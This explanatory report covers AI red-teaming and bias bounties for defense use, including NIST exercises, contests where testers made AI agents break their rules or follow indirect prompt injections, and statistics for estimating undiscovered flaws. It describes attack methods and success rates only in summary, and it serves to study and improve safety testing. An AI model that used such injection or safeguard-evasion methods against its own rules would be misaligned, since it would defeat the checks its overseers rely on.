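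NIST also had people use the applications normally, without trying to break them. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a natural complement to red-teaming. In NIST's sample results, where a higher score means more risk, one spoiler application scored 3.55 out of 10 in red-teaming and 4.29 in ordinary use. The two groups answered different questionnaires, so the gap may not mean much. But a buyer who saw only the red-teaming results would not have known that ordinary users were also having problems. The CDAO described no such trial for its medical chatbots.

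All of ARIA's scenarios were in English. Humane Intelligence tested other languages in late 2024, in a separate exercise with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority on cultural bias in nine countries and languages. The authority is a civilian agency, but the method could also help a defense ministry whose troops work with foreign allies, since Kennedy and colleagues designed it for reuse in other countries.

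### The best thirty, and a report that nobody published

The CAMLIS event took place in Arlington, Virginia, in late October 2024. Thirty people in two teams attacked products whose owners had applied to have them tested. Kennedy and colleagues name neither the products nor the government partner. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* identifies the partner as NIST and lists the targets as Meta's Llama model, the AI platform Anote, Synthesia's video avatar generator, and a security system from Robust Intelligence. It puts the number of researchers at around 40.

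Choosing testers by their scores in an open contest lets in people a ministry would miss if it looked for experts in lists of security engineers. One such tester among the thirty wrote in a blog post, *Red Teaming 2*, that developers now have to worry about "a humanities Ph.D. having the skills to break their model".

A defense ministry could copy the method by running an open contest on harmless scenarios and sponsoring the winners for clearances. It would then spend those months of vetting only on people who have shown some talent. But the contest would select only for the skills it scores. People who are good at getting a model to reveal how a television series ends may be no better than average at noticing a wrong drug dose.

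Letting companies volunteer their products creates a similar problem. A company that expects embarrassing results can choose not to apply, and the military may want to buy from that company.

The thirty testers looked for flaws in six categories from NIST's list of generative AI risks and judged whether the list was useful for this purpose. The Decoder reports that they found 139 new ways around the products' safeguards, and that some categories were too vague to work with. NIST could have used the finding about vague categories to improve its list even if every flaw had since disappeared.

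The full report never came out. The same blogger wrote in *unofficial publication* (2025) that the report documented the flaws and how the testers had exploited them, and noted that the timing coincided with the change of administration in January 2025. WIRED magazine covered the story that August.

According to The Decoder's summary of that story, several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials held back the report to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. One participant suspected resistance to anything related to diversity and inclusion. Another theory was that the government had become more interested in whether AI could help someone build weapons of mass destruction. A former NIST employee said that releasing such studies had already been "very difficult" under President Biden. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

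These explanations are all guesses or second-hand accounts of other people's motives, and politics may well be only part of the reason. NIST published the ARIA report in November 2025, under the same administration, and listed an *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual* in September 2026, so it was still willing to publish at least some work of this kind. But the ARIA report was about recipes and spoilers, whereas the CAMLIS report explained how to break real companies' products, which officials might have hesitated to publish under any president.

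In its July 2025 AI action plan, the administration itself called for much the same testing. It also asked NIST to remove terms such as "misinformation" from its risk framework, which makes the political explanation more plausible.

Military secrecy is an unlikely reason that the CAMLIS report went unpublished, since the testers came from an open contest and the products were commercial. The same could happen after a defense exercise, where officials could also cite classification as a reason to withhold the report. Organizers could reduce the risk by settling before the exercise who will publish the results and by what date.

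### How instructions steer the results

Organizers influence what testers find through the instructions they write. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this influence in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, with partial funding from the Department of Defense. They began by reviewing 228 past exercises and methods, 38 with human testers and 190 automated. The instructions varied widely. Some organizers only told people to "make the AI behave badly", while others named one risk and broke it down into subcategories. Testers had between thirty minutes and two weeks.

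Feffer and colleagues based their experiment on the instructions from five real exercises with human testers. They had an AI model rewrite each text for three kinds of harm: physical harm, psychological harm and harm to people's autonomy. They also described each harm at three levels of detail, for a total of 45 sets of instructions. For physical harm, the broadest version named only the harm itself, the middle one specified loss of life, and the narrowest added a particular poison.

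An AI agent then produced 100 attacks from each set and tried them on five models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. Another AI model judged whether each attack had obtained harmful help. Some of the responses were unusable, leaving 20,812 for the analysis.

| What differed in the instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Detail about the harm | Low 18.3%; medium 16.1%; high 17.3% |
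| Length | Short 18.0%; medium 14.9%; long 19.2% |
| Worked examples | With 21.7%; without 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm | With 15.1%; without 18.7% |

Attacks succeeded more often overall when instructions were very vague or very precise than when they were in between, but the rise at the precise end comes entirely from psychological harm, where success went from 16.0 to 22.7 percent between the middle and highest levels of detail. For physical harm and harm to autonomy, more detail meant fewer successful attacks. On one well-guarded model, physical-harm attacks succeeded 13.9 percent of the time with broad instructions and about 5 percent with more specific ones, apparently because naming a severe harm set off the model's safeguards.

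Worked examples made the largest difference in the table, perhaps because they gave the agent something to imitate. Definitions had the opposite effect, and Feffer and colleagues suspect they triggered refusals. This part of the evidence is weaker because whether a set of instructions had examples or definitions depended on which of the five original texts it came from, and those texts differed in many other ways.

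Changing the kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, nearly as much as changing the model under attack, at about 1.31. But all four properties in the table together explained only about 6 percent of the variation in outcomes, so Feffer and colleagues' claim that instructions "strongly shape" outcomes seems a bit too strong. Their more modest conclusion holds up well: when an exercise finds few flaws of some kind, the reason may be the instructions rather than the model.

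The experiment's main limit is that it used AI agents as attackers instead of people. A stronger attacker model produced the same patterns, so they weren't a quirk of one small model, but this doesn't show how a nurse would react. She might ignore the instructions and try the drug combination that nearly killed a patient last month. Or she might be tired after a shift and type small variations on the example she was given, in which case the effect would be larger on people than on AI agents. The agents were also trying to get help with causing harm, which is a different task from spotting an honest mistake in a summary.

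Even so, the experiment is a good reason to publish instructions along with results. NIST published its instructions, so readers can see that testers of the travel application were given the example of driving from San Diego to Honolulu. If many testers had then reported imaginary roads across the Pacific, readers would know that the idea came from the instructions. NIST also asked red-teamers whether they had come across harmful results outside the scenario, an easy way to catch some of what the instructions left out.

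When the exact text is too sensitive to release, Feffer and colleagues suggest describing its general features, such as its length and whether it contained examples. Even the organizers of an exercise on a classified network could usually do this.

The public has only the spokesperson's outline of the military medicine pilot, in which testers were to simulate realistic situations such as summarizing a patient's record. Officials haven't disclosed whether testers were also asked to compare patients of different sexes or ethnic groups. If they were, it is less surprising that demographic bias is the only kind of flaw the spokesperson mentioned. Similarly, if few of the 800 reports involve wrong drug doses, the models may have handled doses well, or the testers may not have been asked to check them.

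## How reports are judged and repaired

There is almost no public information about how the military medicine pilot's 800 reports were judged. There is a little more about judging in the bias bounty that the CDAO ran some months earlier, mainly because the winner wrote about it.

The office began looking for companies to run the bounty in 2023. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon looking for contractors to set up AI bias bounty programs* (2023) quotes the notice, in which the office asked for help to "algorithmically audit models" and to try out ways of dealing with the risks found. The bounty opened to the public on 29 January 2024, and testers didn't need to know how to code. The official closing date was 27 February, although DefenseScoop's *Pentagon kicks off public bounty for biased chatbots* noted that the event's website listed 11 March. The department offered $24,000 in prizes. ConductorAI,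 which audits AI systems, and Bugcrowd, which runs bounties for many companies, scored the reports.

### What counted as bias

The rules used "the legal notion of bias", according to Nextgov's *Pentagon's new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems*. A model was biased if its output had a disproportionate impact on a group that federal law protects, such as women, older people or veterans. The department's broader technical definition covers any systematic error that comes from incorrect assumptions. Under that definition, a chatbot that always misreads the same Army abbreviation is biased, but a tester would have earned nothing for reporting it.

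A legal definition gives judges a firmer standard than "unfair", but impact is hard to measure in a chat window. Suppose a model marks down every officer whose service record has a one-year gap. The model never mentions sex, but it will hurt more women than men if more women have taken a year off to look after a child. To prove that, a tester would need to know how common such gaps are among real officers, and the bounty's testers had only made-up cases.

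### The winner's account

The winner, an employee of the software company GitHub who blogs as securingdev, described the contest in *Hacking AI Bias while Hacking Human Bias*. The account below is his view alone, and he had money and pride at stake, though he is fairly generous to the organizers.

Testers typed prompts into a chat window connected to an open-source model and pressed a button to report an answer. The prompts had to describe "conceivable but notional" military uses. The first 35 people to produce five valid findings qualified for the contest round, where the top three won most of the money. If all 35 places were filled, the qualifying round produced at least 175 valid findings.

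A race to five findings rewards speed, so a tester in a hurry will try the stereotype most likely to work, then repeat it with a different job title. Judges must decide whether "prefers men for officer training" and "prefers men for software jobs" are one flaw or two. If the flaws were in a website, judges could check whether both reports lead to the same faulty code.

securingdev submitted 150 reports. He asked the model to pick officer trainees from a roster, to choose which companies' proposals should go forward, and to decide which whistleblowers' complaints deserved attention first. By his account, it regularly favored companies led by men with Anglo-Saxon names, and it discriminated against pregnant women. When he asked it to choose people for a medical research project, it leaned toward young men even though the prompt told it to select a diverse group.

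He had three main complaints about the judging:

- The judges dismissed reports as "Not Applicable" because the model had used words like "may" or "likely", for example when it described women as likely to be caretakers at home.
- Some reports passed the check that the answer was reproducible, only for the client to decide that the answer wasn't biased, without giving a reason.
- Bugcrowd gave about a dozen of his reports a lower priority than ConductorAI's scoring implied. When he asked for a correction, the judges rejected those reports altogether. He thinks they would have earned him points if he had kept quiet.

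The judges would have done better to ask what a reader would do with a hedged answer. A promotion board that reads "she may be less available for deployment" will probably remember it despite the "may." The rule about hedged wording is still understandable, since "likely" in a model's answer may reflect an accurate statistic.

The reversed verdicts are harder to assess from outside. The second review may have corrected mistakes in the first. Even so, an organizer should worry when testers conclude that it is safer not to point out an error.

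Before the contest round, ConductorAI changed some of the rules to steer testers toward the kinds of reports it wanted. That is reasonable in a pilot, but a total for both rounds would mix reports judged by different standards. The tester securingdev adapted by recording his tests on video and showing the judges how to restore the formatting of his prompts with a free chatbot, so they could rerun them more easily. It seemed to him that more of his reports were then accepted quickly. If he is right, acceptance depended partly on how easy a report was to check, and a serious flaw could have been passed over because the tester explained it badly.

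He concedes that the organizers had no established categories for such flaws and no clear guidelines for deciding what counted as biased. In a friendly meeting afterward, he urged the organizers to tell testers when they had seen enough reports of one type.

### Ten identical answers

securingdev's most striking piece of evidence is a test that he repeated. He gave the model five candidates, asked it to choose three, and got the same three people ten times in a row. He put the chance of this happening at random at less than 0.06 percent.

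The chance is in fact far smaller. Five candidates can form ten different groups of three:

C(5,3) = 5! / (3! × 2!) = 10

A model choosing at random would have a one-in-ten chance of repeating its first trio on each later run, so the probability of nine repeats is (1/10)⁹, or one in a billion. His figure of 0.06 percent, or six in 10,000, is 600,000 times as large.

But neither number is evidence of bias by itself, because both compare the model with random selection, and nobody expects a chatbot to choose at random. A model's operator can set how much randomness goes into its choice of words, and at a low setting it will give nearly the same answer every time. It would also keep picking the same three candidates if they had the best records, or if it tended to favor whoever came first in the list.

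Testers can check whether a trait affected the model's choice by swapping it. Suppose the model picks Captain James Miller over Captain Sarah Miller. The tester exchanges the two first names, leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged, and runs it again. If the model picks the same record, now under Sarah's name, the name wasn't the reason for its choice. If it switches to the other record, now under James's name, the name probably was.

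One swap could still be a fluke, and running the same pair twenty times adds very little if the model is set to repeat itself. It is better to write 20 different rosters and run each of them once in each version. Say the swap changes the outcome for 12 rosters, and in 11 of those the change favors the man's name. If names made no difference, each change would be equally likely to favor the woman's, like a coin toss. The chance of at least 11 heads in 12 tosses is

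(12 + 1) / 2¹² = 13 / 4,096 ≈ 0.3 percent

This is a much less spectacular number than one in a billion, but it answers the question that the bounty was asking.

securingdev writes that he held most factors constant and changed the one he was testing, so he may well have done something like this, although the only figure in his post is the one for repetition. Organizers could simply require a swapped pair with every report. It would take the tester a minute, and it would have settled some of the arguments about "likely" and "may", because the judges could have checked whether the model used the same words about a man. Swapping names would not expose the model that marks down career gaps, since it treats James with a gap just as badly as Sarah with one.

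### The bounty that did not follow

The CDAO announced two bias bounties in January 2024 and said the second would "soon follow". The announcement, reprinted by HSToday (2024), also named a further partner, BiasBounty.AI. The second bounty seems never to have happened. When the CDAO looked back in January 2025, it mentioned one earlier exercise with a financial bounty. The medicine pilot may have replaced the second bounty, but nobody has said so.

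The CDAO hasn't published results from the first bounty either, so there is no official count of reports or findings and no list of the prompts that worked. Craig Martell, who then led the office, had said the outcome "could powerfully impact" the department's AI policies, but the announcement stated only that the department "may consider" the results as a basis for research and recommendations.

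Bugcrowd now sells the method commercially as private "AI Bias Assessments". Its staff rate each report on a severity scale, and the tester gets paid once the customer approves the finding. In Bugcrowd's advertisement for the service, ConductorAI's founder calls the bounty "highly successful". Bounties normally give the customer final approval. This does little harm if the customer wants to know about its flaws, but it would be a bad arrangement for a company that needed a clean report to win a defense contract.

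### How the department repairs ordinary bugs

The bias bounty copied its format from Hack the Pentagon, a program where the department has a much better record of following up. The 2016 pilot opened on 18 April, and the first report came in after 13 minutes, according to HackerOne's *Hack the Pentagon*. HackerOne ran the platform and screened the reports so that the department's staff could focus on the valid ones. Over 1,400 people registered, and 250 of them submitted reports.

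The organizers accepted 138 reports as legitimate, new and specific enough to act on. The department fixed every one, according to the U.S. Digital Service's *Identifying Security Vulnerabilities in Department of Defense Websites*. The contract cost $150,000, about half of which went to the testers. That comes to about $1,090 per repaired flaw, not counting the time engineers spent on the repairs.

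A bounty of this kind ends after a few weeks, and anyone who notices a flaw later needs somewhere else to report it. In late 2016 the department therefore set up a permanent vulnerability disclosure program, which accepts reports all year and normally pays nothing. Staff at the Department of Defense Cyber Crime Center (DC3), which runs the program, check that they can reproduce a flaw and rate its severity. They then pass it to the system's owner through the headquarters that defends the department's networks, as DC3's *DIB-VDP Feasibility Study* describes, and track it until the owner has dealt with it. They tracked flaws by hand at first, and automatic tracking began in 2018, according to a DC3 announcement.

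A case from April 2026 shows how simple a repair can be. Researchers reported that some military systems were running a vulnerable version of Grafana, a program that turns data into charts, and that an intruder could use the flaw to run their own code. The flaw was already listed in the public catalog of known vulnerabilities as CVE-2026-27876, and Grafana's maker had already published security fixes. DC3's *Bug Bytes April 2026* (2026) tells system owners to install the latest approved version. One company was responsible for the fix, and the same update worked on every affected system.

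Even with bugs like these, a large share of reports lead to no action. The table combines DC3's running total with The Record's figures for Hack U.S., a week-long bounty in July 2022, and figures from DC3's *Myte Byte* for a sister program that covers defense contractors' systems.

| Scheme | Reports submitted | Judged worth acting on | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hack U.S., one week in 2022 | 648 | 349 | 54% |
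| Disclosure program, 2016 to April 2026 | 59,698 | 33,086 | 55% |
| Contractors' program, 2025 | 231 | 128 | 55% |
| AI bias bounty, 2024 | Not published | Not published | Unknown |

The three known shares are very close to one another. Applying them to chatbots would be rash, but they are a good reason not to treat a raw count of AI reports, such as the medicine pilot's 800, as a count of flaws.

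The number of accepted reports that led to a repair is harder to determine. DC3's *Vulnerability Disclosure Program* (2024) counts over 28,000 "mitigated threats" among more than 50,000 reports by May 2024. About a year earlier, The Record had put the number of reports that needed repair at 25,762 out of roughly 45,000, or 57 percent. At that rate, about 28,600 of 50,000 reports would have needed repair. Perhaps the owners fixed nearly all of them, or perhaps DC3 counts a report as mitigated at an earlier stage than an outsider would assume. CyberScoop's figures for one record year are similarly ambiguous, because 2,836 of 4,013 reports led to "mitigation activities" that may not have worked.

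The official figures for the contractors' program contradict each other. DC3's *Annual Report 2025* lists 39 successful mitigations to date. The *Myte Byte* infographic lists 128 successful and 29 unsuccessful mitigations for 2025 alone, a total of 157, which exceeds that year's 128 accepted reports. A note that the larger figure includes data from the "Top 5" organizations may explain some of the gap.

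All of these totals come from the people who run the programs, and an outside audit can be less favorable. The Department of Commerce OIG's *Audit of the Department’s Vulnerability Reporting and Resolution Program* (2025) found that the department's disclosure program was "not fully effective".

Hack the Pentagon is in a weaker position than it used to be. By October 2022 it had organized over 40 bounties, according to the Defense Digital Service's *Hack the Pentagon & Bug Bounty 101* (2022). In December 2023 it launched a year-long bounty with invited researchers. A contractor could, in under 72 hours, set them to work on a single critical flaw across all the department's public systems, according to the CDAO's *Continuous Bounty* (2023). The Defense Digital Service has since dissolved. DC3 inherited the bounties and has requested funding for them in the budget for fiscal 2028, which starts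 in October 2027.

### Why a biased model is harder to repair

Suppose the judges accept a report that a chatbot favors men for officer training. Someone then has to fix the bias, and could try to do so at several points in the system.

| Where to intervene | Who controls it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model's training | The developer | It is slow and expensive, and other answers may change too |
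| Hidden instructions that the chatbot gets before each conversation | The vendor or the office running it | The model may not follow them |
| The roster, with names removed beforehand | The office's own software team | Membership of a women's rugby club still reveals a candidate's sex |
| The permitted uses | Whoever sets policy for the office | Staff may go on using the chatbot for selection anyway |

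None of these people is clearly responsible for fixing the problem, and each can say it is somebody else's job. securingdev argues that hidden instructions can't remove a bias that comes from the training data, so developers have to curate the data instead. His medical research example does show an instruction failing. But the claim that only retraining can fix the problem seems too strong, because an office can often remove the names or keep the chatbot out of personnel decisions, and either is much faster than retraining a model.

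In the CDAO's bounty, nobody was in a position to repair the model. The department was testing an open-source model as an example and had no contract under which it could demand a better one. The developer of such a model may release an improved version, but copies already on military servers stay as they are until somebody replaces them. The same is true of old copies of Grafana, but replacing a language model carries the added risk that the new version will show different biases, for example about pregnant women. On some of Chang and colleagues' medical prompts, newer versions of ChatGPT failed where the oldest had not.

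To check the repair, the tester also needs new rosters with new names and jobs, and enough of them to tell an improvement from luck. Rerunning the original prompt is not enough, since a chatbot may pass it by chance or because the developer trained it on that example.

The Department of Defense's general rules don't settle which AI flaws belong in the ordinary repair system. Its instruction on managing vulnerabilities, *DoDI 8531.01* (2020), covers all software, firmware and hardware on the department's network. A security hole in a chatbot's login page is clearly a vulnerability, but it's less clear that a chatbot's preference for men is one, and it would be hard to give that preference a catalog number that anyone could act on. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issued *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) with the NSA and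 partners in Japan, the Netherlands and Britain, and its guidance for suppliers still relies on such numbers.

Vague reports make flaws harder to repair. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations. Developers told them that they need to know the model's version and how the tester accessed it, such as through a website or another company's product, to repair a flaw. Most of the forms collect only the model's name. An engineer repairing a military chatbot would also want to know which hidden instructions and documents were in use, which an outside tester usually can't see.

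Some flaws affect several companies. If a clerk finds that the same planted instruction works on Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok on GenAI.mil, all three vendors need to know, as does the office that runs the portal. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass such reports on to competitors, so a flaw reported to Google may stay unfixed at OpenAI. The Senate bill that Vincent describes would make large contractors report to the department, which could at least put the information in one place.

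Figures on how often reports about AI systems lead to repairs are scarce. According to a figure attributed to Google, about one report in six led to a mitigation in the first year of its AI bounty, which began in 2023. That figure is old for this field, and it doesn't show what share of real flaws Google fixed, since many of the other reports may have been duplicates, mistakes or outside the rules.

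### Legal protection for testers

US law makes it a crime to break into a computer without authorization, and a volunteer who probes a military website is doing something similar. The department therefore offers a safe harbor, a promise not to pursue legal action against people who look for flaws in good faith and follow its rules. DC3's *Vulnerability Disclosure Program* page lists this protection among the program's main features. In January 2021, the department extended the program from its public websites to every system that the public can reach.

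The department's promise helps less with AI. The public can't reach GenAI.mil, so outsiders can't test it under the program. They can test the public version of ChatGPT, but the promise doesn't bind OpenAI, so they need the company's permission too. Some developers give it. In 2024, for example, Microsoft had a bounty for its Copilot assistant that paid $4,000 to $30,000 and included its own safe harbor.

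Many testers are more likely to lose their accounts than to be prosecuted. Someone who asks a chatbot how to poison a water tank to see whether it refuses looks just like someone who wants to poison one. Unless the company knows about the test in advance, its safest response is to ban both.

The medicine pilot let testers stay anonymous, but only three of the 12 systems in Longpre and colleagues' survey do. A safe harbor may not be enough in a few cases, because the evidence is illegal to possess. Longpre and colleagues have in mind child sexual abuse images, which a tester may not keep even as proof that a model produced them. A clerk whose chatbot reveals something secret has a milder version of this problem, since she can't paste the answer into an ordinary web form.

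### One form for every flaw

Longpre and colleagues propose a shared reporting form called FLARE-AI. It begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the last stops the ordinary process and directs the person to the proper authorities. The other answers determine which questions come next. Only six fields are compulsory, but a thorough tester can fill in up to 30.

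The form then produces a report that other organizations' software can read. The tester can keep it or send it in one go to any of several dozen developers, security agencies and public databases. Now she may have to fill in a separate form for each. These forms range from seven fields at OpenAI's bounty to 53 at MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government. Many of the researchers Longpre and colleagues spoke to didn't know some of these channels existed.

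The plan has drawbacks, several of which Longpre and colleagues acknowledge. A collection of unrepaired flaws would be very useful to attackers. FLARE-AI reduces that danger by not storing reports centrally, but each additional recipient is another place a report can leak from. Small developers may lack the staff to connect their systems to it. People will also disagree about what counts as a flaw, as securingdev and his judges did, and using a common form won't resolve those disagreements.

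An easier form could also make triage worse. Recipients wanted more detail while testers wanted fewer questions, and if every report goes to ten organizations, ten teams may end up sorting the same poor report. Longpre and colleagues tried early versions of the form with security researchers, who used them to report real flaws, but Longpre's team hasn't yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs.

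None of the 12 surveyed systems belongs to a defense ministry. Since the code is open source, a ministry could run its own copy on a secret network and collect reports from staff who use the fielded model. It would then have to decide which reports to share with the model's developer, who is often the only one who can retrain the model.

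## What the number of findings says about flaws not found

Even if all 800 reports from the military medicine pilot described real flaws, the average of four per tester would measure how productive the testers were. A second afternoon of testing might have doubled the count without making the models any less safe. A doctor also couldn't use the count to estimate how often a summary leaves out an allergy in ordinary use.

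### What moves the count

The organizers of the big public contests published more than the CDAO did, so their figures better show how much a count depends on the setup. The DEF CON figures in the table include reports that judges rejected, while the Gray Swan figures include only successes.

| Exercise | Testers | Attempts | Reports or successes | Per tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON, 2023 | 2,244 | 17,469 conversations | 2,702 | 1.2 |
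| Military medicine pilot, 2024 | Over 200 | Not published | Over 800 | About 4 |
| Gray Swan, spring 2025 | Almost 2,000 | About 1.8 million | Over 62,000 | About 31 |
| Gray Swan, late 2025 | 464 | 271,588 | 8,648 | About 19 |

The DEF CON contest lasted two and a half days and offered 21 challenges, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages*. ITPro Today reports that judges accepted 76 percent of the submissions meant to show faulty math, but only 20 percent of those in which a tester tried to make a chatbot excuse human rights violations. An overall success rate would therefore depend on which challenges people picked.

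The DEF CON data can't show which company's model did worst, because the conversations aren't labeled by vendor. According to the official report, summarized in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), some vendors supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied a model with extra layers of protection around it.

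Gray Swan, a company that runs public red-teaming contests, held a much larger contest in March and April 2025. The UK AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models, sponsored it together with several developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes how testers tried to make anonymous AI agents break their rules in 44 simulated workplaces. An AI judge gave the first verdict, and human experts handled appeals. All 22 models failed repeatedly on every type of forbidden behavior.

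The $171,800 in prizes rewarded speed, the total number of successes, and being the first to break a model. Prizes for totals encourage testers to repeat what works, while prizes for being first encourage them to look elsewhere, so splitting the same money differently would probably have produced a different count. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) object to treating red-teaming as a hunt for as many "gotcha" flags as possible. That seems right for a buyer, who has no use for repeated reports of the same flaw.

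In the next Gray Swan contest, one person wrote 63 successful attacks that differed by only a few words. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, found this group when they compared 2,679 of the successful attacks. They had removed attacks with identical text before counting, but near copies stayed in. The 63 attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios. A bounty that paid for each success would pay for 63 findings, but an engineer might need to make only one repair.

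Even the success rate of a single contest depends on which attempts are counted. Testers in that contest could try an attack privately before submitting it for judging. Successes made up 3.2 percent of all attempts, but 12.8 percent of the 67,634 that were submitted. Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading their rates as measures of security in real use, partly because effort was uneven and a few skilled people strongly influenced the results.

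The difficulty of the tasks also affects the success rate. In a ten-day contest that HackerOne and the training company Hack The Box ran in September 2025, about 98 percent of the 217 active players solved the introductory task, and about 34 percent solved the last one (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025, *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*). The wording of the instructions can change the success rate too, as Feffer and colleagues showed.

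Organizers may also change what they count. The 2023 DEF CON contest asked for single examples of bad behavior. A year later, the organizers wanted proper evaluations of a model, according to AI Village's *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32*. *To Err is AI* (2024) reports that 495 hackers took part and could earn a bounty by convincing a panel that the model's public documentation needed a correction or an addition. One report might rest on dozens of bad answers that would each have counted separately the year before.

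*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares the problem to a medical trial. It would be a mistake to call a new drug better because more of its patients survived two years than survived three years on the old one. People make much the same mistake when they compare success rates from exercises with different rules, attackers or definitions of success.

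This will matter more as contests become routine. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds of the later Gray Swan contest in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. The organizers planned new scenarios and the latest models for each round, so a fall in successful attacks from June to August could mean safer models, harder scenarios or fewer participants. The same report calls a three-week public bounty the "largest and most realistic AI red-teaming challenge to date". One of the bounty's sponsors, Reflection, signed one of the May 2026 agreements for the military's classified networks.

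### How much a clean run proves

Sometimes an exercise turns up no failures of a certain kind. How reassuring that is depends on the number of trials. If a model fails at a rate *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance of getting through *n* of them without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, statisticians usually look for the rate at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

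(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3, and the shortcut is known as the rule of three.

Suppose testers get 10,000 clean answers in a row. The upper limit on the failure rate is then 3/10,000, or 300 failures per million uses. If each of GenAI.mil's roughly half a million near-daily users asked ten questions in a day, a model at that limit would fail about 1,500 times that day. To bring the limit down to one failure per million uses, testers would need three million clean answers. For a crowd of 200, that is 15,000 answers each, or 500 hours of work per person at two minutes per answer.

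ITPro Today reports that one well-known trick failed in all 580 tries at DEF CON in 2023, so the rule gives an upper limit of 3/580, or about one success in 190 tries. This limit applies only to the trick as those visitors used it on that mix of eight models. It doesn't cover an attacker who later improves the trick.

The trials also have to be independent, which is easy to get wrong. If the 10,000 clean answers came from asking 100 questions 100 times each, they are good evidence about those questions, but users will ask others. As a sample of what users might ask, the exercise has only 100 trials, so the limit is 3/100, and up to 3 percent of users' questions could still cause trouble.

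Asking each question only once can miss flaws, because a model may refuse a dangerous request on one try and answer it on another. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to five fairly small open-weight models. One model answered 1.6 percent of the requests harmfully when asked once. After 10,000 tries per request, 74 percent had produced at least one harmful answer. The extra tries also reversed the ranking of two models, so a buyer who compared single answers might have picked the worse one.

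### What repeated findings reveal

How often testers report the same flaws helps in estimating how many remain unfound. Testers who keep reporting the same few problems have probably found most of what they are able to find. There are probably many more to find if nearly every report describes something new.

Suppose the organizers of an exercise have 800 findings and sort them into 120 kinds. These numbers are invented. Sixty kinds turned up once, 20 turned up twice, and the other 40 kinds account for the remaining 700 findings. The chance that the next finding will be of a new kind is approximately

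kinds seen once / all findings = 60/800 = 7.5 percent

This is because 60 of the 800 findings are the only ones of their kind. If all 800 were shuffled, the last would be the first of its kind only if it were one of those 60, a chance of 60 in 800. This is the Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing developed while breaking German Enigma codes in the Second World War, according to his colleague I. J. Good. Böhme's *STADS* (2018) applies it to software, treating bugs like animal species that a biologist is trying to count.

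The estimate can be quite far off in a sample this small. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a mathematical guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − γ, the error for *N* findings is no larger than

1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ) / N)

For 800 findings and 95 percent confidence (γ = 0.05), this comes to 18 percentage points, so the true chance of a new kind could be as high as about 25 percent. The actual error will usually be smaller, because the guarantee has to hold however common or rare the different kinds are.

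The 7.5 percent is the chance that the next finding will reveal a new kind of flaw, but most conversations don't produce a finding. If one test conversation in ten produced one, the chance that the next conversation would reveal a new kind of flaw would be 0.75 percent.

The estimate also doesn't account for how serious the flaws are. If only 30 of the 800 findings are dangerous, and 12 of those are each the only one of its kind, the chance that the next dangerous finding will be of a new kind is 12/30, or 40 percent. An organizer who published only the overall 7.5 percent would make the search for dangerous flaws look far more complete than it was.

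A second formula estimates how many kinds exist in total. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies these ideas to the risks of using machine learning systems, refers to it as Chao's lower bound, from 1984. If *S* is the number of kinds seen so far, f₁ the number seen once and f₂ the number seen twice, the estimate is

S + f₁² / (2 × f₂) = 120 + 60² / (2 × 20) = 120 + 90 = 210

By this estimate, testers in the example missed at least 90 kinds of flaw. The formula starts from the simple case where all the rare kinds are equally rare. If each turns up λ times on average during the exercise, and f₀ is the number of kinds that nobody found, probability theory gives f₁ = λ × f₀ and f₂ = (λ/2) × f₁. Eliminating λ gives f₀ = f₁² / (2 × f₂). In reality some kinds are much rarer than others, and the rarest are the most likely to be missing from the data, so 210 is a minimum and the formula can't give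 a maximum.

The two estimates suggest that each missing kind is rare. If 90 unseen kinds share a 7.5 percent chance, each would account for about one finding in 1,200 on average. Their rarity is somewhat reassuring when the flaws are honest mistakes, but much less so when an enemy is looking for them.

*Blind-Spot Mass* also applies the idea to situations that came up too rarely in testing to judge. For example, a chatbot that correctly shortened one helicopter repair order has passed a test on helicopter repairs, but one pass is too little evidence to rely on it for other repair orders.

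### Deciding what counts as a new kind

All of this depends on how the organizers sort the findings. Like the judges of the bias bounty, they must decide when two similar reports describe the same flaw. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), a paper on a different subject, shows how the sorting rule can change the total. It sorts short pieces of text into kinds by how many words they share. With a strict rule, nearly every piece was its own kind, and the total seemed to have no limit. With a looser rule, the same data gave totals of about 191 kinds for one task and 550 for another.

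*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) suggests a more practical definition, in which a failure counts as new if the existing repairs wouldn't have prevented it. If one added instruction stops a chatbot from omitting warnings about both rotor blades and fuel, the two omissions are the same kind of flaw. The drawback is that somebody has to repair the first flaw, or at least work out how, before anyone can classify the second.

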